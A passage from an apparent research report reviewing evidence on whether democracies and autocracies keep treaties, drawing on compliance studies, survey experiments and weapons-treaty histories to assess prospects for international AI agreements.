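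Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, reasoning that targets resist less when they believe the other side is serious. After allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated that targets resisted about 27 per cent of the time against democracies, single-party states and monarchies in which a ruling family shares power. The figure rose to 37 per cent for military regimes, 44 per cent for new democracies and 48 per cent for personalist regimes. Earlier researchers had found a democratic advantage because they put all autocracies into one group. However, her data measure whether foreigners believe threats, and a government whose threats are believed may still cheat on a treaty.

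Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) went further and argued that democracy can make a state less reliable, because the majority that made a promise may not be the majority that has to keep it. Elections are one cause, since a new government may reject what its predecessor agreed, as the United States did in 2018 with the nuclear agreement with Iran. But majorities can shift even when nobody changes their mind. Imagine three equal groups of voters whose country has promised to defend an ally:

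| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fight | Send arms | Stay out |
| B | Send arms | Stay out | Fight |
| C | Stay out | Fight | Send arms |

Groups A and C prefer fighting to sending arms, A and B prefer sending arms to staying out, and B and C prefer staying out to fighting. Each option loses to another by two to one, so the outcome depends on which pair the legislature votes on last. A dictator with settled preferences avoids this problem, but his successor may not.

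### The selection effect

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can overstate its effect if states sign mainly the treaties they would have kept anyway. This distortion is called the selection effect. For example, imagined among 100 states, 40 would avoid a practice without a treaty and the other 60 would not. If only those 40 sign a treaty banning the practice, all members avoid it and no non-members do, so the treaty looks completely effective even though it has changed nothing.

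Selection can also hide or reverse a difference between democracies and autocracies. Suppose half of the 100 states are democracies, and 30 democracies and 10 autocracies would avoid the practice even without a treaty. If only these 40 states sign, both groups of members have perfect records, although democracies behave better overall. If voters press all 50 democracies to sign, and the treaty still changes no state's conduct, compliance is 60 per cent among democratic members and 100 per cent among autocratic ones, because the democratic members now include 20 states that engage in the practice.

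Some scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement was a minor problem. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) recounts the general objection that George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised in 1996: states may keep treaties because the treaties are shallow, requiring little that members would not have done anyway. Compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore poor evidence that a state would comply with a deep one. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons is probably shallow, since no leader wants an accidental nuclear war, but a limit on the size of AI training runs would be deep for any state that expected to win an AI race.

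The most detailed dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other members to impose such restrictions, and she attributed this to the damage a breach would do to their reputation in financial markets.

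Von Stein re-examined the same records, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The Fund generally urged countries to accept the article only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein estimated the decision to sign and the later conduct together, to allow for unmeasured causes such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect that the usual method attributes to the treaty, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions.

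Simmons and Hopkins replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), published alongside her article. They objected that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, since a government that cleans up its conduct because it intends to sign is already responding to the treaty. They also argued that her model was technically unsound, and that most of the drop in her estimate came from a different way of accounting for the passage of time. When they removed the correction for selection and kept the rest of her model, the estimated effect a year after a country's last restriction rose only from 13 to 16 points.

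In their own analysis, they compared countries that had signed with similar countries that had not. They searched 1,634 six-year periods in the histories of non-signatories for matches to 66 signatories, based on past restrictions, wealth, trade, democracy and other measured traits. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories.

| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
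|---|---|
| Simple gap between signatories and others | 50 points |
| Simmons's original model | up to 27 points |
| von Stein, first year without restrictions | 13 points |
| von Stein, later years | close to 0 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries, year after signing | 24 points |

The margin of error on the last figure runs from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot account for traits that nobody measured. Von Stein had also anticipated the point about early clean-ups. She questioned why, if governments were building a reputation, they restricted payments more often in the years after signing than in the year they signed. Neither side proved its case, but even the most favourable matched estimate is half the simple gap. Comparing a treaty's members with non-members is therefore likely to overstate what the treaty achieves.

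Research on human rights treaties shows how much selection, meaning which states choose to join, can distort a result. Researchers found that states which join these treaties are more likely to commit abuses, and some took this to mean that governments sign to improve their image. Yonatan Lupu, whose work Washington Monthly summarised, used the treaties each government had joined to estimate its preferences, much as researchers infer American legislators' views from their votes in Congress. He found that selection could probably explain the pattern. Simmons herself later described the available corrections for selection as highly imperfect.

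If von Stein is right, a treaty can still be useful for screening out unreliable governments, as long as joining demands more than they are willing to do. If an AI agreement required states to admit inspectors before joining, outsiders would learn more about its members than if it required only a signature.

### Comparing regimes across agreements

Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, modelled signing and compliance together and divided autocracies into types. In one type, which she calls "bossism", a single leader rules through a party. These regimes were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all. The result held under many changes to the statistical model. It complicates Weeks's findings, because personal rulers who depend on an army did not show the same pattern.

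These findings suggest that China's reliability depends less on its being an autocracy than on whether its Communist Party can still restrain Xi, who had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018. If it can, both Weeks's and Chyzh's findings suggest that China would keep treaties about as well as a democracy. Otherwise, China would resemble the one type of autocracy that does worse.

Chyzh also found that every kind of regime was more willing to sign with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply afterwards. Some of the bosses' poor record may therefore reflect agreements that neither side took seriously. This fits Dothan's claim that breaches are contagious. He argues that democracies play an assurance game, in which they comply if they expect others to, while autocracies play a prisoner's dilemma and cheat even on a partner who complies. With the assurance payoffs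 of the previous section, a state should comply only if at least two thirds of the states it deals with do. If 34 of 100 compliant states defected, the rest would then start breaking the rules too, and it would take 67 compliant states to bring them back into compliance. But Dothan offers no data on compliance, and Chyzh's results suggest that only a much smaller group of autocracies behaves as he describes.

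Dothan, Kovac and Spruk later looked for contagion in votes of the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2023. They identified 188 resolutions on violations of international law, used 75 of them in their main models, and scored each country by how far its institutions differed from the violator's. Each unit of difference raised the chance of a vote to condemn by between 2 and 4.5 percentage points in most versions of the model. When they analysed democracies and autocracies separately, the link held only for democracies.

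Dothan and colleagues call such votes compliance, an unusual use of the word. A government that broke a treaty would count as compliant if it condemned another state's breach on the same day. In a further test, they found the link in both groups, though it was stronger in democracies. However, they built that test's compliance score partly from the institutional difference, so the two would be linked even if governments voted at random. The paper also assumes that autocracies break international law more often, which its data do not test.

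Tobias Risse put UN votes to a more suitable use, measuring what governments say they support. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, he coded 1,178 resolutions from 1994 to 2016 and recorded who had sponsored them. More democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever had proposed them. There was no overall difference on nuclear weapons, but democracies gave more support to proposals from other democracies and less to those from autocracies. If governments treat powerful AI as they treat nuclear weapons, a sound proposal from Beijing would lose votes from democracies because it came from an autocracy.

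A state's strategic position can also matter more than its regime type. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, found that smaller states back arms control less when they have a major-power rival, because major powers can shape the terms in their own favour. Rivalry between two major powers made little difference to their support. In 2025 the United States and Russia opposed a resolution on military AI that a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

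### Alliances

Alliances offer a clear test because a war shows whether allies do what they promised. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues examined alliances from 1816 to 1944 and found that when war tested these promises, states kept them about three quarters of the time. An earlier count put the figure near a quarter because it was based on the assumption that every alliance was a promise to fight, when many promised only neutrality or consultation. Leeds later found that, in the same period, autocracies and major powers violated their alliances more often, as did states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

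Leeds also tested the argument about changing majorities in 2009, with Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel. When a new leader with different supporters took office, autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance, but democracies did not. That counts against Gartzke and Gleditsch, who had looked at whether states intervened when an ally went to war and found democracies less reliable. The two groups asked different questions, though, and a democracy could keep an alliance in force for decades and still hesitate to fight when its ally goes to war.

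Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, suspect that both results do not identify the real cause. Stable states with settled borders are more likely to become democracies, and they also face fewer wars in which they would have to honour a promise. When Gibler and Nieman modelled how states develop, they found that democracies were no more reliable than other regimes. Alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable. In a summary for general readers, they attribute reliability to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out.

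Democracies may also promise less. Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in *Careful Commitments* that democracies tend to write alliances with limited obligations, such as a duty to consult, which are easier to honour than a duty to fight. As with shallow treaties, a good record of keeping such promises is weaker evidence of reliability because the promises require little. Allies also do not always rely on democracies' larger promises. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that after President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. Fear of Russia would explain much of that, but a government that fully trusted the pledge would have had less need to spend.

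### Nuclear weapons programmes

Christopher Way and Weeks (2014) found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to try to build nuclear weapons than other autocracies or democracies. They argue that a personalist ruler fears foreign intervention, distrusts a strong conventional army that might overthrow him, and has nobody around him who can veto an expensive and risky programme. Nuclear weapons appeal to such a ruler because they protect him without empowering his generals, and some military AI would appeal to him for the same reason.

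Their result concerns the pursuit of weapons, which breaks a treaty only if the state has joined one. The United States, Britain, France, Israel and India were democracies when they built their first bombs. Israel and India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their bombs did not violate it. Iraq and Libya, both under personalist rule, joined the treaty and ran secret programmes. A count of violations would therefore miss a state that is dangerous but breaks no treaty.

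To test whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself restrained its members, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used each government's record of ratifying treaties to account for what it wanted before joining. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons than comparable non-members. This is better evidence about arms control than any findings on IMF commitments, because the treaty requires many states to give up a weapon that some of them would otherwise want. But members without nuclear weapons also accept inspections, and statistics cannot easily separate the effect of the promise from that of the inspections.

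### The laws of war

Rules on military AI would bind commanders in combat, who have strong reasons to break them and are seen by few neutral witnesses. The laws of war, which protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded and ban certain weapons, are therefore the closest comparison among the rules that researchers have studied statistically.

In a 2007 study, the political scientist James Morrow coded how each side behaved in the interstate wars of the twentieth century, issue by issue. He found that reciprocity mattered most. Each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty violated it less than democracies that had not, while ratification made little difference among autocracies. Selection could explain part of this, since a democracy that expects to violate a treaty may decline to ratify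 it.

Compliance also depended on who could break the rule. States kept the ban on chemical and biological weapons comparatively well, but did much worse with the rules on treating civilians and prisoners. Using poison gas takes a government order, but any frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner. A rule on human control resembles the ban on gas in this respect, because the high command decides whether a drone's software must wait for an officer's approval. A government that wanted to comply could therefore do so more easily than it can control thousands of soldiers.

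In 2006, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states which had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states which had not. This held for democracies that had joined, and for wars in which both sides had joined. Regime type did not explain the killing either. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they had expansive aims.

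The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Morrow's results combine many rules, including some that states kept well, while Valentino and his colleagues counted civilian deaths, and Morrow's data also show poor compliance on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's evidence suggests that a democracy that has signed a treaty is somewhat more likely to comply with the laws of war as a whole, but the evidence from Valentino and his colleagues suggests that its signature does not protect civilians when its government believes that killing them will help it win.

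Alexander Downes studied interstate wars since 1816 and found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to attack civilians in wars of attrition. States attacked civilians mainly when they were desperate to win or to reduce their own losses, or when they wanted to annex land and remove the people living there. Downes attributes the difference between democracies and autocracies to elections, because leaders who expect voters to punish them for dead soldiers have a reason to target the enemy's population rather than risk more troops. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War and the American bombing of Japanese cities in the Second both fit this account.

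Drones that choose their own targets would appeal to the same leaders because they too spare soldiers' lives. Public accountability, which should make a democracy keep its treaties, might then lead it to give up human control of them in a long war. Downes's data end before any such weapon was in wide use, so this is an inference from how democracies used blockades and bombers.

### When nobody can see the breach

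In most of these fields, somebody notices a violation. Traders know at once when a government refuses them foreign currency, and the IMF reviews its members' policies every year. An ally knows whether troops have arrived. Torturers work in secret, but survivors and relatives can testify, sometimes years later. It is harder to detect that a drone fired without waiting for an officer's approval, because the people it hits cannot tell whether anyone approved the strike, and the crew who could tell are bound by military secrecy.

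When breaches are hard to detect, every mechanism that is supposed to favour democracies is weaker. Voters cannot punish a breach they never hear about, no court receives a case, and the state's reputation abroad does not suffer. In the earlier calculation, a leader who valued next year at 70 per cent of this one would keep an agreement if the other side discovered cheating within a year, but would cheat if discovery took five years. Even if democratic leaders do take a longer view, slow detection soon cancels that advantage.

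Secrecy has already had this effect in democracies with nuclear weapons. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* describes earlier research which holds that some of what these states do is outside democratic control. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier for the government to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning, even though France had elections, courts and a free press.

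Democracies may still have an advantage if insiders can tell a legislator or journalist what they know at less risk than in an autocracy. That advantage depends on an insider being willing to talk, and no cross-national data yet show how often such disclosures would work for military software.

Results from older fields apply best to AI rules whose violations leave public evidence, such as bans on exporting chips or publishing a dangerous model, and worst to rules requiring human control of weapons. Even the restraint that Morrow found between enemies depends on each army observing the other's conduct. If each side merely suspects that the other's drones attack without waiting for an officer's order, reciprocity gives both a reason to stop requiring that order for their own drones.

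## Experiments with citizens, officials and role-players

In statistical studies, it is hard to separate the effect of a treaty or a form of government from the effects of everything else that differs between states. Experiments avoid part of this problem. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, give only one group a piece of information, and compare the answers. If the groups are large enough, they are alike on average in every other way, so the information explains the difference. But researchers can't randomly assign people to live in a democracy or an autocracy, so they can test the reasons why regime type might matter but not regime type itself. Most experiments also use imaginary situations, and a cabinet that expects an attack may act differently from a person filling in a questionnaire.

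### Whether voters punish a broken commitment

Michael Tomz gave the first direct evidence of audience costs in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In his survey experiments, people disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down. Disapproval grew with the level of escalation and was greatest among politically active citizens.

*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory again in seven democracies. In one experiment, some respondents read about a leader who made a threat and did not carry it out, and others read about a leader who made no threat. In another, respondents read about torturing captured fighters for information, and some also learned that torture violates treaties their country has joined. About 2,000 people in each country took part in the first experiment and about 3,000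 in the second.

| Country | Fall in leader's approval after an empty threat (scale of 1 to 7) | Fall in support for torture after learning it is illegal (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Brazil | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Israel | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| India | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| All seven | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Leaders who made empty threats lost approval in every country studied, even India, which V-Dem counts as an autocracy. The effect of the law was much smaller, and in Germany and India it was hard to distinguish from chance. In India, Israel and Nigeria, average support for torture was above the midpoint of the scale.

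The larger effect is also less relevant to treaties. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that voters may punish an empty threat because the leader was inconsistent or because they disliked the threat in the first place. Only the first reason applies to a broken treaty. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues measured the reaction to threats separately and found that people disliked threats in some countries and favoured them in others, so the figures in the table mix the two effects in unknown proportions.

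Pressure from abroad can further discourage states from breaching an agreement. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure for enforcement. They found that foreign criticism moved American opinion towards compliance, and that the size of the shift depended on what the criticised country had done.

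These experiments support the first step of the audience-cost mechanism, since voters dislike inconsistency and, to a lesser extent, illegality. They do not show that voters would still care on election day, or that a leader would give up a military advantage to avoid their disapproval. The researchers also presented each breach as an established fact, whereas a government accused of letting drones fire without an officer's approval could deny it.

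A rival's conduct may also matter more to voters than the law does. In another of the seven-country experiments, respondents read that a foreign country had made it either harder or easier for companies from the respondents' country to buy firms there. Those who read that it had become harder were more supportive of tighter rules on foreign buyers at home, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. That is more than twice the effect of the torture ban, although the two subjects are very different. The original torture experiment, from 2013, had varied whether the enemy tortured prisoners. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues dropped that condition to simplify the text, so their results do not show whether the law still matters to people once the other side has broken it.

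### Breaches by foreign governments

Voters can also put pressure on other countries by supporting or opposing aid to a government at war. In 2019, political scientists asked about 2,000 people in each of three countries, the United States, Britain and France, to judge an imaginary civil war. The description of each side's forces varied by one word, with reports that they were either "following" or "violating" international laws on combat.

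On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of a government that followed the law was 0.57 in the United States, compared with 0.42 for one that violated it. The gap was wider in Britain (0.56 and 0.38) and narrower in France (0.52 and 0.43). The effect of compliance did not differ significantly between versions in which the imaginary government was a democracy and those in which it was an autocracy. In a smaller American follow-up with 549 people in 2024, compliance mattered more when the conflict affected important American interests.

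Approval led to little willingness to act. The share of Britons who supported sending troops to help the government rose from 12 to 16 per cent if it obeyed the law. The results suggest that people in democracies can apply the same standard to democracies and autocracies, but the experiment used an unnamed country, which is easier to judge fairly than a real ally or rival.

There is less evidence from autocracies. In a survey experiment in Brazil and China, people in both countries gave more weight to whether the United Nations had approved a military action than to whether its target was a democracy. Chinese citizens can evidently care about international approval, even though they cannot vote out a government that acts without it.

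### Support for weapons that choose their own targets

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, often appeal to public revulsion. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed such weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel in her sample.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added experiments that varied the circumstances. Support rose when respondents learned that other countries were developing the weapons. He later told The Colgate Maroon-News that the moral qualms went away once adversaries were building and using the technology.

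Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), and Horowitz defended his experiment a week later in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*. Their results are compatible, because people may oppose a weapon in general and still want it if an enemy has it. The second attitude matters more for a treaty, because governments usually come under pressure to break a rule when they suspect that a rival has already broken it.

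Horowitz and Maxey (2020) later argued in *Morally Opposed?* that opposition to a new technology may reflect doubts about whether it works as much as moral objections. *Algorithmic Aversion?* compared three concerns Americans might have about autonomous weapons: accidents, unclear responsibility for mistakes, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended mostly on how often people expected the weapons to make errors. If so, opposition should weaken as the weapons improve, even if no human controls them.

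Nearly all this evidence was American until Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. They varied what participants were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

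A larger survey gives reason to doubt that the form of government explains that last difference. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI. Support was generally higher in China and in Taiwan, a democracy. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise their army in a survey.

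In every country, people gave the lowest rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But on average, only people in Britain opposed it, rating it 3.89 on a scale of 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. The question described a defensive system, so the ratings probably understate opposition to one built for attack.

Jungherr and colleagues did not assign people to different conditions, so their survey cannot show what causes these views. One result is still relevant to the hope that shared danger will produce restraint. People who saw AI as riskier for society were slightly more in favour of its military use, including the fully autonomous system. Some may have reasoned that if AI is powerful and rivals are building it, their own country needs it too. Others may think AI is important, with large benefits and large risks. The survey cannot separate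 these explanations.

### Officials

Voters rarely decide whether a state complies with a treaty. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid describes the closest test of the people who carry treaties out, an experiment with 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. The bureaucrats work in ministries and agencies across ten policy areas.

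Schmid's design is a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical options that differ in several features at once. Each bureaucrat considers treaties that vary in subject, the values they represent, how they are enforced, and how many other democracies and autocracies comply. Because these features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes a bureaucrat's preference for complying.

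The published abstract contains no results, only expectations. Schmid and his colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, above all with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap when a treaty covers a technical subject, when it protects a state's autonomy, or when most other autocracies comply. If they are right, the two groups would differ little over a duty to report AI accidents and much more over a ban on AI surveillance of citizens.

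Even clear results would leave the main comparison open to dispute. The researchers can vary the treaties at random, but they can't randomly assign officials to countries, so a gap between democratic and autocratic officials could also come from differences in wealth, training or alliances. Officials in either kind of state may also give the answer their superiors would like. The study also leaves out generals and heads of government, who would decide whether to follow a rule on weapons.

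### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid 338 people recruited online to play a race in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending in each additional round. When it ended, the player in front won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were tied.

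Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, though only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Even with the maximum at 90 per cent, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it.

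Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

They then looked for other patterns and found that a rival's Unsafe choice in the last round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next, if that player had just chosen Safe and the two were level. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, much as Stafford and colleagues' model would predict. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices.

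The paper's title claims more than the experiment can prove. Fernández Domingos and Han assigned the level of risk at random, but not who fell behind. Players fell behind because of their own earlier choices and their rivals', so the link may not be causal, as they acknowledge. A stronger test would handicap some players at random from the start.

The game also differed from a race between states in two ways that probably matter. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster with advanced AI could harm both sides. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, so they could copy a rival's carelessness or caution. Governments often have to guess what their rivals are doing.

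### Role-playing exercises

Strategy exercises add detail that a paid game leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, participants play government and technology company leaders making decisions as AI advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the players were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were difficult to align with their governments'.

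These are facilitators' observations, not comparisons between groups assigned to different conditions, so they cannot show how often real governments would trade safety for speed or prove that cooperation caused the better outcomes. Players might have cooperated more in games that were already going well. If designers write rules that make races dangerous and agreements helpful, players will also tend to reach those conclusions. Such games are better for finding possibilities that planners had overlooked, such as a company that refuses to follow its government's strategy.

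In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each exercise starts with a crisis caused by advanced AI, and the players recommend a response. This is closer to a cabinet's work than a survey is, and it can show which options officials choose when time is short. But every player acts for the United States, so the exercises cannot show whether China would keep an agreement. To compare the two governments, researchers would need Chinese and American officials to play the same crisis under the same rules. Even then, the players would not face the risk of losing a war or being overthrown.

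## How states of different kinds have kept weapons treaties

Leaders facing a real risk of war or overthrow have had to decide whether to keep treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and landmines. In the best-known cases, autocracies secretly broke these treaties, while democracies gave notice and withdrew. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept to limits on the nuclear missiles that mattered most to them, even though they were enemies.

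### Secret germ weapons and nerve gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ and toxin weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The United States had given up its own germ weapons a few years earlier. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as civilian makers of medicines and vaccines. When anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme existed.

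Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that until he toured American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States had a secret programme too. The belief was convenient for him, but without inspections he had no good way to test it. American compliance therefore did little to encourage Soviet compliance.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still violates the Biological Weapons Convention. The department also assesses that China, which joined the treaty in 1984, had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and that North Korea has one now. These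 judgements come from a rival of all three states, and much of the evidence is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the report's 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

The department finds that the United States complies with all its arms control obligations. But in 2001, American journalists revealed that the government had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called this defensive research, while some arms control specialists thought it broke the treaty. That year, the government also rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

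The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Syria declared 26 locations and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But from 2014 the inspectors could not confirm that the declaration was complete, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. In 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

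Proof of the hidden stock came only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government cooperated. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* recounts that in May 2026 the OPCW confirmed its teams had recovered more than 70 rockets and bombs from undeclared sites, along with ingredients for sarin and thousands of pages of documents. In August the teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. A UN official quoted in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* said this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Inspections under Assad had still achieved a good deal by removing the declared chemicals and raising early doubts about the rest, but they could not find what he had not declared.

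### Cheating inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq was a member throughout Saddam Hussein's rule. Inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq built equipment to enrich uranium at other sites. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They soon found the programme, although Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment.

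The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. By the end of 2024 it was in force in 142 member states, the U.S. Department of State reports. UN inspectors also oversaw the destruction of most of Iraq's chemical weapons. But Iraq had destroyed others, along with its biological weapons, in secret in 1991 and without full records, so it could not later prove that they were gone, and its earlier deception made its compliance hard to believe. Two democracies, the United States and Britain, invaded in 2003 on the confident but mistaken claim that Iraq still had such weapons, and they found no stockpiles.

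North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so its declaration had left out some plutonium. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

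Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. It kept the reactor shut for eight years, with inspectors present. The United States delivered oil late, and by 2002 workers had only begun to lay the foundations of the new reactors, which were due in 2003. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day's, arguing that the notice it had given and then suspended in 1993 counted for the rest. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

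The State Department finds that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal. Withdrawing did not cancel the earlier breach. But North Korea's conduct varied with the terms. It kept the frozen reactor shut while inspectors watched, and began enriching uranium, which they could not see.

### Democracies that left or finished late

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could expect to strike first and survive the reply. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of the country, and later admitted the breach, according to The Washington Times (2010). But Moscow had stopped work on the radar long before the United States left the treaty in 2002, and President George W. Bush said the United States was leaving because it needed defences against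 missiles from terrorists and rogue states. Russia kept to the treaty until the end. The day after the American exit, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It has since built new types of nuclear delivery system, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that President Vladimir Putin says they are intended to counter American missile defences.

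A Russian breach contributed more to the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Russia had secretly built and deployed the SSC-8 missile, which the United States gave as its reason for leaving the treaty in 2019. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty, and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States tested a missile of the banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. It had a real grievance, but it also wanted such missiles itself, not least because the treaty had never bound China.

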